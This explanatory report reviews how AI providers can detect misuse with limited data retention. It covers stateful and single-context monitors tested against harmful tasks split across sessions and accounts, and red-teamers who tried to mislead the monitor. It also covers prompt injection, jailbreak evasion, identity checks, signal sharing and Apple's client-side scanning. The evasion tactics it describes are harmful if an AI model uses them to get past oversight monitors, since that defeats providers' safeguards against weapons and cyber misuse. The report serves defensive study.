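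To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid their test attack in a stream of harmless conversations from existing collections of coding and web-browsing tasks. They used 50 attack tasks, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and repeated the experiment five times with fresh background traffic. The stateful monitor and the single-context monitor they compared it with both used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge, so the difference between them comes from memory rather than a better judge.

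| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-context | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single-context | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Memory improved the results in every comparison, though by less than the use of ten sessions might suggest. At 10 to 1, the stateful monitor caught roughly 6 to 12 percentage points more attacks at a similar false positive rate (the share of legitimate activity wrongly flagged). The single-context monitor did fairly well partly because the scoring was generous. It counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even though the attacker might still complete the others.

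Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The figures in the table do not show this clearly, since the gap is still about 11 points at 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the two settings have different false positive rates. But the explanation is plausible. With more traffic, more ordinary work resembles some part of an attack, and clusters fill with harmless entries. A real provider probably has a much higher ratio of harmless to harmful conversations, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage would remain in practice.

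The stateful monitor also detected attacks earlier. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the 99th percentile of harmful steps before detection was 25.4, compared with 37.2 for a single-context monitor that caught 68.3 percent of attacks. Missed attacks count at their full length in this measure, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer of them. The extra delay was negligible for about 99 percent of traffic, which only had to be scored and assigned to a cluster. The remaining requests had to wait for the model that reads across accounts.

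The false positives are a bigger obstacle. At a rate of 1.47 percent, the monitor would wrongly refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, and staff would have to review any that users disputed. The rate might be lower in a real service, because Brown and colleagues used a small general-purpose model and a deliberately strict policy that prohibited even the break-in exercises used in security training. It could also be higher, because the background traffic came from ordinary coding and web tasks and probably included few honest security teams, whom such a monitor is most likely to mistake for attackers.

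The experiment also did not group accounts by customer, and the monitor could compare all of them. The results therefore do not separate the benefit of comparing accounts within one customer from that of comparing them across customers. They do not show how well a separate monitor for each customer would detect misuse.

After these tests, six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and they produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They found that pieces of one attack could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous entries could also stay in a buffer too long and cause false positives. In response, Brown and colleagues made the monitor consult several related clusters at once and rank the entries by suspicion.

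The exercise also produced some of the best evidence that other sessions contain information a single one lacks. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, while within a single conversation the rate rose over the first few thousand tokens (fragments of words) and then levelled off. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, although it was not designed to. People developing a jailbreak tried variants in several sessions, sometimes under new user IDs, and the variants fell into the same clusters.

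The monitor caught 528 (82 percent) of the 644 sessions in which the attackers tried to mislead the model that reads across accounts. It caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within a single conversation. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Memory for one account, and memory without accounts

A year earlier, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of memory that covered one user at a time in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Their benchmark consisted of hard questions, mainly about biology, that strong models refused and weak models could not answer. Only about 1 percent of the questions they generated met both conditions. They then used software to break the questions into smaller ones that looked harmless, and measured how well monitors could recognise the pieces.

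They reported the results as AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

To add memory, they kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. A long run of ordinary work would push earlier evidence out of a simpler buffer of the latest prompts. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. Stronger models apparently make better use of the same history, so memory may help more with current models, which are far more capable than either of these.

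The design works only if a provider can tie a user's activity to one stable account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could change accounts, but note that opening new ones takes money and effort and may itself look unusual. The result is mildly encouraging for a provider that keeps each customer's history separate, because storing 30 prompts per user takes little space and the method never compares one customer with another.

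*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses no account data. It compares each request with every earlier request on the service, whoever sent it. It does this with two encoders, which are models that produce embeddings. The first represents the literal meaning of the text. The researchers trained the second to place the pieces of one harmful plan close together, even when they concern different subjects. If a new request is nearly identical in meaning to an old one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, which stops it from suddenly blocking a common harmless question. If the request is new but the second encoder places it close to an earlier request, TwinGate blocks it.

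In tests on harmful plans absent from its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of about 77 percent of plans while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. On average, the first block came between the second and third piece. Requiring three matching earlier requests instead of one lowered the share of plans caught to 51 percent, because the evidence often arrived too late.

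That false positive rate is much lower than the one Brown and colleagues report, but the two tests are hard to compare. TwinGate's data were single questions instead of long agent sessions, and software generated all the harmful pieces, using the same method for training and testing. TwinGate shows that a monitor can compare requests without keeping their text, but it still stores two embeddings and a decision for every request, including harmless ones. Embeddings are derived from what customers wrote, so a strict promise to keep nothing would rule them out too.

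Sun, Zhao and colleagues found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that pooling evidence becomes much less effective when a provider cannot link the accounts to one actor.

### What a single context still reveals

A monitor that reads only the current session can still be very effective at detecting misuse. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial agent transcripts. Some contained a harmful task that the user had divided into steps within one conversation. Others contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. On the divided tasks, a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message reached an AUC of 0.90, and one that read the whole conversation reached 0.96.

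The monitor's instructions could matter more than the amount of text it read. When the monitor that read everything was instructed to judge the purpose of the tasks, it did little better than guessing on prompt injections, with an AUC of 0.52. When it was instructed to judge the agent's latest action, it scored 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on injections. A provider can make this change even under zero data retention, because an agent's latest request usually includes the earlier conversation.

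Timing was a weakness. Pramod and colleagues checked whether a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. On divided tasks, the best set-up's first flag fell in that window in only half of the harmful transcripts, even with a false positive rate of up to 10 percent. Most mistimed flags came too early, often in response to preparatory steps. An early flag can still prevent harm, but it interrupts the agent before it has done anything wrong, and many users who begin the same way are honest. One model wrote all the conversations, so real ones may be harder to monitor.

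The best evidence from a live service comes from a safeguard that Anthropic built to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how it works. A first check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. This check needs very little extra compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made. In a trial on Anthropic's real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, while an earlier version had refused 0.38 percent. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a single method that drew out answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

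Some of the improvement came from combining evidence within one conversation. The older system judged prompts and answers separately, while the newer classifiers read each answer together with the prompt that produced it. An answer can look innocent until it is read with its question, much as a session can look innocent until a provider compares it with others. In an intermediate test, this change in design roughly halved the number of serious weaknesses found per attempt, although the figure for the newer design is based on only two cases.

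A single flag is very informative when the false positive rate is low. If a classifier caught 90 percent of harmful exchanges and flagged 0.05 percent of harmless ones, each flag would have a likelihood ratio of 1,800, making it stronger evidence than five of the mildly suspicious sessions combined. Isolation between customers does little to hinder detection itself when misuse is as recognisable as the chikungunya proposal that Anthropic's classifier blocked.

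## Detection from account data and reports, without reading content

A provider that deletes every prompt still knows who its customers are, how they pay and when they use the service. Companies that run encrypted messengers have fought abuse for years with little more than this kind of data. Their methods are good at finding fake accounts and bulk abuse but much worse at finding harm done by a customer who looks genuine, and some of the methods depend on victims reporting the abuse.

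### What a provider still knows

When a customer signs up, the provider usually gets a name, an email address, a network address and some device details. Billing adds a payment card or bank account and a daily record of use. For each request, the provider can also see the time, the size and the key that authorised it. Some providers also keep classifier scores, as Anthropic does under zero data retention. One borderline score means little, but several at the same hours from accounts that share a card would justify a closer look.

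Agents can also leave records of the tools they called and the outside systems they contacted. Whether the provider has these records depends on where the tools run. If the provider hosts the agent's browser, its servers open the connections and can log each destination. If the customer's software runs the tools, the provider sees a tool call only as text in a response, and it deletes that text with the rest of the content. It could still keep a count of the calls to each tool, such as forty command-line calls and three web searches.

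| Record | Accounts it can connect | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration details | Those with similar names, email addresses or phone numbers | Buys accounts from several sellers |
| Payment | Those that share a card or bank account | Uses stolen or prepaid cards |
| Network address and device | Those run from the same machines | Rents proxies or cloud servers |
| Timing and volume | Those that start, stop or switch models together | Adds delays, which slow the work |
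| Classifier scores | Those with similar runs of borderline results | Makes each request look harmless |
| Tools and destinations | Those that contact the same outside system | Runs the tools on its own machines |

Most of these records are evidence that accounts are linked, meaning that one actor controls them or that they serve one operation, but they are much weaker evidence of harm. Two accounts might be a thousand times as likely to share a payment card if they have the same owner. But honest companies also pay for many accounts with one card, so a shared card may be about as likely whether the owner is honest or an attacker, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

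### SynchroTrap: finding accounts that act in step

The best-documented method of this kind is Facebook's SynchroTrap, which finds accounts that do the same things at about the same times. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the system. An attacker has a limited number of machines, and a buyer of fake followers wants them by a deadline, so the attacker's accounts tend to act together. In one case, 450 accounts advertising diet pills spent a week uploading photos from a small set of network addresses.

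SynchroTrap reduces each action to three items, ⟨U, T, C⟩. U is the account, T is the time, and C is something the attacker would find costly to vary. For logins and photo uploads, C is the network address. For page likes, Instagram follows and app installations, it is the page, person or app that the accounts target. Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same C and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour:

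C₁ = C₂ and |T₁ − T₂| ≤ 1 hour

The system then computes the Jaccard similarity of two accounts, which is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions across both accounts. If each account follows ten people in a week and eight of the follows match, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. Two unrelated accounts with one match would score 1/19, or about 0.05.

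SynchroTrap connects every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats each connected group as a cluster. Two dissimilar accounts can therefore be in the same cluster if a chain of similar accounts joins them. This helps uncover large, loosely coordinated campaigns, but it can also include innocent users. Facebook limited that risk by discarding clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost every account in the larger ones was malicious. It also reversed only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster, so people whose accounts had been hijacked kept their ordinary posts.

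Comparing only accounts that share a target greatly reduces computation. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If the accounts are split evenly among 10,000 targets, 100 to each, only about 50 million pairs need comparing. At Facebook, the daily comparisons took a few hours and the weekly grouping took about 15 hours.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security staff checked random samples of them.

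| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Malicious, in the sample | Missed by Facebook's other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No earlier system |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No earlier system |

In the three activities that other systems already covered, about 87 percent of the accounts SynchroTrap flagged were new discoveries. This is strong evidence that comparing accounts can reveal abuse that checks on single accounts miss. But the samples contained only flagged accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. The high accuracy also applies only to large clusters.

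An attacker can try to avoid detection by spreading actions over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the number of accounts that could act on one target without being detected. If the detection period contains w time windows, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them. For a week of one-hour windows, that is about 2 × 10^49 accounts, which is too high to constrain an attacker. The practical obstacles are that extra addresses cost money and a slow campaign may miss its deadline.

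SynchroTrap needed no labelled examples, but it worked in batches and had to wait until accounts repeated their actions. Later systems were trained on accounts that platforms had already caught. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes a classifier that assesses accounts registered by one actor as a group, since each may look legitimate on its own. Platforms now act on a far larger scale. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* reports that it removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9 percent of them before anyone complained. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta removed, so it does not show how many fake accounts remain.

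### How WhatsApp finds abuse it cannot read

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company detects bulk messaging even though end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading messages. When an account registers, WhatsApp checks whether its phone number is similar to ones that spammers used recently and whether its network has a bad history. It then monitors how fast the account sends messages. An account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, is almost certainly abusive, and software bans it immediately. WhatsApp also checks whether the "typing" notice appears before messages, because some spamming programs fail to imitate it.

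The last check comes when other users block or report an account. A group can organise reports to get an innocent person banned, so WhatsApp gives more weight to a report about a first message from an unknown number than to a report from someone who contacted the accused first.

In 2019, WhatsApp had 1.5 billion users and banned about two million accounts a month. Roughly 20 percent of the bans came at registration, and over 75 percent of the banned accounts had no recent report against them. According to Meta, WhatsApp now bans tens of millions of accounts a month. Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies* (2026) reports that it banned 5.47 million accounts in India in April 2026, about a quarter of them before any complaint. This share may not measure the same thing as the 75 percent from 2019, so the difference is not good evidence that detection from behaviour has got worse.

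These counts come from WhatsApp itself, which does not say how many bans were mistakes. Indian users filed 9,421 appeals against bans that month, or about one for every 580 accounts banned. Spammers have little reason to appeal, but some innocent people probably do not appeal either, so the number of appeals does not measure the error rate.

### Proving what an encrypted message said

When a user reports an encrypted message, the platform has no copy to check the report against, and the user could have invented the message. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted chats in Messenger, solves this problem. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) explains how such schemes work.

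The sender's app computes a commitment, a short string tied to the message that doesn't reveal it, and puts the key that opens the commitment inside the encrypted message. The platform cannot read the message, but it uses its own secret key to create a tag for the commitment, then sends the encrypted message, commitment and tag to the recipient. The recipient's app decrypts the message and rejects it if the commitment does not match. To report the message, the recipient sends the platform the text, the opening key, the commitment and the tag. The platform checks that it created the tag and that the commitment opens to that text.

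In a sound scheme, a recipient cannot report a message nobody sent (receiver binding), and a sender cannot deliver a message that the recipient is unable to report (sender binding). Facebook's original design lacked sender binding for attachments. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) broke the design in *Fast Message Franking* with an objectionable image that recipients could not report.

Franking leaves unreported messages private. Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) promised that nobody, including Meta, could see a message "unless you choose to report a message to us". One drawback, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation under encryption, is that senders can no longer deny to the platform that they wrote a message, although they can still deny it to outsiders who lack the platform's key. *Outside Looking In* (2022) notes that some encrypted services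 do not offer franking.

A genuine message can still mislead if the reporter leaves out the ones around it. In an example from Namavari and Ristenpart, Bob replies to a cheerful message from Alice just as she sends news of a loss. If Alice reports the exchange without her first message, Bob seems to be mocking her loss. In their remedy, transcript franking, the platform counts how many messages each person has sent and received and stamps the counts on every message. A moderator can then reconstruct the order of the reported messages and see how many are missing. For a two-person conversation, the platform has to store only four numbers.

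### Which abuses these methods catch

Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed online services about which methods of detecting abuse work without reading content at will. Thirteen people from 11 organisations replied, covering services from a website with 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp. All thirteen services relied on user reports. Nine used metadata, which is information about a message or account other than the message's content, and nine scanned content automatically. For each of 12 kinds of abuse, respondents chose the most useful of these three methods. The table shows eight of the 12 kinds, and the row totals are below 13 because some respondents did not know or did not answer.

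| Abuse | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of child sexual abuse | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Grooming of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| False information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |

User reports ranked first or tied for first in every category except images of child sexual abuse, where content scanning ranked first by a wide margin. Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption would severely weaken some kinds of detection and only slightly weaken others.

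The row on phishing and malware matters most for AI providers, because this abuse is closest to what attackers want from agents. Among the nine services that scanned content, four found scanning most useful against it, two preferred reports and one preferred metadata. Services that had the choice therefore leaned towards reading content. However, the numbers are very small, and the survey did not define "most useful". It also dates from 2021, when automated scanners were much worse at judging context than today's language models, so a similar survey now might rank content scanning higher.

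### Why agents are a harder case

WhatsApp can treat automation as suspicious because people normally type their own messages, but businesses buy access to an agent in order to automate work. A business's software may send thousands of requests an hour with nobody at a keyboard, and its use may jump from nothing to heavy traffic on the day it launches a product. Limits that catch spammers on WhatsApp would therefore flag many of the agent provider's best customers.

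SynchroTrap's matching rule has a similar problem. Many honest companies run their software from the same cloud services and schedule jobs on the hour, so shared addresses and timing are weak evidence. Facebook already had some network addresses with more than 100,000 users a day. Matching accounts by target would work better, because unrelated customers have little reason to probe the same manufacturer's login page. But this requires a log of destinations, which the provider often doesn't have.

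A minimum group size would also miss small operations. The pool of more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic traced to Alibaba would easily exceed Facebook's minimum of 200, but the Iranian operator's 16 organisations, the 29 accounts of the man who produced fake political news, and an attack run through three invented firms would all fall well below it. A provider could lower the minimum, but groups of three customers that contact the same website within an hour are extremely common, and nearly all are innocent.

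User reports, the favourite method in Pfefferkorn's survey, depend on a recipient who objects, but the person reading an agent's output is often the one misusing the agent. A company whose files an agent has stolen may find traces of a rented server in its logs but nothing that identifies the model, so it doesn't know which model provider to tell. The owner of a stolen key can at least see the thief's use on the bill. Tips from other platforms and researchers usually come after the damage is visible.

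A provider that hosts the agent's browser could mark its outgoing traffic so that website owners know where to complain. Traffic from attackers who run the tools on their own machines would not carry the mark. The counters used in message franking could show whether a customer has left steps out of an agent log that it hands over for review, but franking does not solve the shortage of people to complain.

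### What identity checks add

A provider can limit fake accounts by requiring proof of identity before it opens an account. WhatsApp gets part of this benefit from phone numbers. One SIM card is easy to buy, but thousands are expensive and awkward to collect, and some countries require identification for each. An identity check also makes a banned customer easier to recognise. In Pfefferkorn's survey, eight of the nine services that used metadata tracked earlier reports against an account, but only five tracked earlier reports against the person behind it.

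Identity checks mainly affect attackers who need many accounts, so they could make large-scale copying much more expensive but hardly affect a small intrusion. If a false identity good enough to pass the check cost $20, replacing the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's first model-copying case would cost $480,000, while identities for three fake firms would cost $60.

Identity checks also don't stop attackers from using accounts stolen from real owners, who could pass the checks themselves. Of the malicious accounts that SynchroTrap caught promoting rogue Facebook apps, attackers had stolen about 64 percent through malware or trickery, and 29 percent were fake. Likewise, an AI provider's business customer could pass an identity check while someone else uses its stolen keys. Resellers cause a related problem because the provider may verify the reseller carefully but know nothing about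 the people who use its accounts.

Identity checks also burden legitimate users. A large bank already signs a contract and has staff to handle the paperwork, but a student or a two-person company may have to wait for approval, and some people lack documents that the checking service accepts. The provider or a contractor also ends up with copies of identity papers, which are a target for thieves.

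### What account data reveals about a customer

Privacy advocates object that metadata can be as revealing as content. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* challenged Facebook's use of WhatsApp as a model of privacy, even though WhatsApp encrypts its messages. In Pfefferkorn's survey, five of the nine services that used metadata drew on a user's social graph, the record of who is connected to whom. This record can expose a journalist's source even if no one else reads their messages.

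Records of the pages an agent visits can also expose a business customer's secrets. If a law firm's agents spend two weeks opening one company's financial filings late at night, the record could reveal a planned takeover. A drug maker's searches might show which disease it is working on. Web addresses often contain the search terms themselves, and Pfefferkorn notes that the same data can count as content or metadata depending on the context. A provider could therefore delete prompts as promised and still have much of the information the customer wanted to hide.

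The objection is weaker against payment and usage records, which a provider needs for billing anyway. It is strongest against logs of the outside systems that agents contact, which are also the records most likely to expose an attack divided among several customers. Replacing the destinations in those logs with counts would protect the law firm, but the provider could no longer see that three customers had contacted the same manufacturer.

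### Sharing signals between companies

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of both Google's Gemini and other companies' AI tools. Companies have to share their findings with each other to connect activity across several services.

Online platforms have long used hash lists to detect known illegal images. A hash is a fingerprint of a file, and a platform can compare the hashes of uploads with a shared list without sharing the images themselves. As Pfefferkorn points out, this method cannot detect a new image until someone has reviewed it and added its hash to the list. It would work well for malware files that attackers reuse, but poorly for prompts, because attackers can keep rewording them.

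The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online, started the Lantern programme in 2023 to help companies share information about accounts. A company that finds an offender can pass on signals such as an email address or username, and other members use them to look for the same person on their own services. A match is a reason to investigate, and each company decides for itself what to do about the account. A similar exchange could help AI providers recognise customers whom a competitor has banned, if those customers reuse details such as an email address.

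AI developers have a narrower arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an information-sharing agreement that the industry body's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to access models without authorisation or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, including to detect misuse and profile attackers.

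A romance scam that uses a chatbot in the ordinary way does not fit clearly into any of these categories. The Forum argues that the narrow scope keeps the information useful and members willing to take part. It also warns that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or losing a competitive advantage. Its lawyers had to design the exchange to comply with antitrust law.

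Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws in the first year. It does not give the number of attackers or accounts that the exchange helped identify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies are the victims of this copying, so they have an unusually strong reason to cooperate. They have less incentive to warn a competitor about fraud against the public, although Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its September cases with industry partners where appropriate.

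The Forum's limited membership leaves gaps, because an attacker can do part of the work on a model run by a nonparticipating firm or on a downloaded model that no provider monitors. The Forum plans a trial with nonmember AI companies, and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia, may eventually extend sharing to more companies. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the Alliance announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange covering threats that involve agents.

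Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose a thief copies a small company's payment card and uses it on several fraudulent accounts, and a provider bans the company as a result. If the provider passes the card number on and others act without checking, the company loses every service at once and has to appeal to each provider separately. Under zero data retention, the providers would struggle to clear the company, because none would still have the prompts that could show its work was honest.

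## Client-side scanning and the dispute over encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that delivers the message cannot read it and therefore cannot check it for images of child sexual abuse, and people who trade such images will not report one another.

Client-side scanning is a proposed way around the problem. Software on the user's device checks content before it is encrypted and sent, and alerts someone if it finds a match. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), intelligence and police agencies have lobbied for it since 2018, and Apple was the first to propose a concrete design. Apple's design is relevant to AI providers because it would have revealed a pattern while hiding the individual items that made it up.

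### Apple's design, step by step

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a plan that included finding known abuse images among photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, the company's online photo storage. This part did not cover messages, and a phone with iCloud Photos switched off would not have checked any photos.

The phone would first have computed a perceptual hash of each photo, using Apple's version, NeuralHash. A perceptual hash stays the same when someone slightly crops an image, resizes it or converts it to black and white, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes.

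Each phone would also have carried a list of hashes of known abuse images. Apple does not have such images, so the hashes would have come from child-safety organisations, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of this material. Apple (2021) explains in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* that it would have used only hashes supplied by at least two organisations under different governments. The same list would have come with the operating system for every user in the world, and Apple promised to publish a checksum so that users could confirm they had the standard version.

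Apple wanted to keep users from reading the list and to keep its own servers from learning about photos that were not on it. It used private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. In Apple's version, only Apple would learn the result. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the mathematics.

To prepare the list, Apple converts each hash into a point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. Apple multiplies every point by the same secret number, α, and puts the results in a table on the phone. It also gives the phone a fixed point, G, and the product L = αG.

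When a user uploads a photo, the phone converts the photo's hash into a point H and looks up P, the table entry in the place where that hash would be. It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

Q = βH + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone derives an encryption key from S and sends Apple Q but not S. If the photo is on the list, P equals αH, so S equals αQ, and Apple can calculate S from Q and the secret number α. If the photo is not on the list, S looks random to Apple, which cannot work out the key. The phone cannot tell which case applies because it does not know α. In the full version, each hash has two possible places in the table, so the phone does the calculation twice.

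The key protects a safety voucher, a small encrypted package that the phone uploads with every photo. The voucher contains the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy, behind two layers of encryption. A match lets Apple open the outer layer. The inner layer has a second key, which is the same for all photos in the account. The phone never sends the key itself, but each voucher contains one share of it.

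### How a threshold secret works

Threshold secret sharing splits a secret so that a set number of shares can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Suppose the second key is the number 7 and the threshold is three. The phone chooses a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

Each matching photo gives Apple one point on the curve.

| Matching photos | Points Apple has | Possible values of the key |
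|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 10) | Any number |
| 2 | (1, 10), (2, 15) | Any number |
| 3 | (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22) | Only 7 |

With two points, Apple learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve of this type that passes through both points. Only one such curve passes through all three points. Its values rise by 5 and then by 7, so the previous rise must have been 3, and the key, which is the value at x = 0, is 10 − 3 = 7. Apple can now unlock all three low-resolution copies, including the two it could not read before. The real system uses a longer formula and arithmetic in which very large numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so a partial set of points reveals nothing about the key, not even its approximate size.

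Apple planned an initial threshold of 30 matches. Below that number, Apple could still have counted the vouchers whose outer layer opened, so phones would also have uploaded dummy vouchers that looked like matches. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) gives the example of an account with 95 apparent matches, 25 real and 70 dummy. Because the real matches fall below the threshold, Apple could not open any of the photos or tell how many of the matches were real.

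Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would have checked the low-resolution copies with a second, different hash. Human reviewers would then have looked at the copies and, if they confirmed the finding, disabled the account and reported it to NCMEC.

Apple chose such a high threshold so that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. When it compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's hashes, it found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the measured rate. At that rate, a library of a million photos would produce one false match on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be roughly 1 in 10^33 if false matches were independent. But they are not always independent, for the same reason that suspicious sessions are not. If one photo happens to match, 40 nearly identical shots from the same afternoon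 may match too.

The threshold applied to each account separately. Every account had its own inner key, so Apple could not combine shares from different accounts. Someone who spread 100 known images evenly over five accounts would have had 20 matches in each, too few for Apple to open any of them.

### What the critics objected to

*Bugs in our Pockets* appeared two months after Apple's announcement. Its 14 signatories include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography. They praised Apple for using top talent and publishing the design. They mainly objected to what the cryptography could not control.

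The mathematics stops Apple from learning about photos that are not on the list, but it does not restrict what goes on the list. Apple promised to refuse any request to add other material. Abelson and colleagues doubted that Apple could keep this promise, since it had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. The rule about two governments would not help if, for example, Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes. There was also a precedent in China, which in 2009 required all new computers to include Green Dam, a program it presented as a pornography filter. The program also searched for political and religious terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities, and a flaw in it let any website a user visited take over the computer.

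Abelson and colleagues also argue that a secret list cannot be held to account. The law forbids publishing abuse images, so the public cannot check what the hashes represent. Apple offered to let auditors confirm that every hash came from the participating organisations, but this would not show which images the organisations had used. An attacker could alter an illegal image until its hash matched that of a protest photo, then have the altered image added to the list in the usual way. An organisation that inspected the image would see only genuine abuse material. Apple answered that its reviewers would see a low-resolution copy of the protest photo and reject the match. This review protects users as long as a government does not also control the reviewers.

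Tests of NeuralHash soon showed that false matches were a practical problem. An early version was already in iOS 14, and within about two weeks outsiders had worked out how it functioned. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had created pairs of different images with the same hash, called collisions, and released a tool for making more. Researchers also found accidental collisions in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images, but these are weak evidence against Apple's error rate because a collection of that size contains about 100 trillion possible pairs. The deliberate collisions are more serious because someone could send a victim innocent-looking images that trigger an alarm, or flood the system with false alarms.

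Apple pointed to the threshold, the second hash and the human reviewers, which together make it difficult to get an innocent person reported. An attacker would have to plant at least 30 images, fool a hash that Apple keeps secret and then deceive a reviewer. Abelson and colleagues reply that Apple could lower the threshold under government pressure.

None of these safeguards prevents evasion. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly imperceptible changes let 99.9 percent of images escape detection. A person could also avoid the system by turning off iCloud Photos.

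Apple delayed the launch after the collisions appeared and shelved the plan in 2022 (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

### The case for scanning

Supporters argue that nothing else can find abuse images exchanged through encrypted services. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that curates lists of known images, wrote in November 2025 that matching against such lists is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. Eurochild has quoted a coalition of children's rights groups that wants a permanent legal basis for companies to search voluntarily for every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them sexually.

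The amount of material that scanning finds on services without end-to-end encryption supports their concern. Abelson and colleagues note that Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in 2020. They add that there are no proper statistics on outcomes, so the number of reports does not show how many children the scanning protected.

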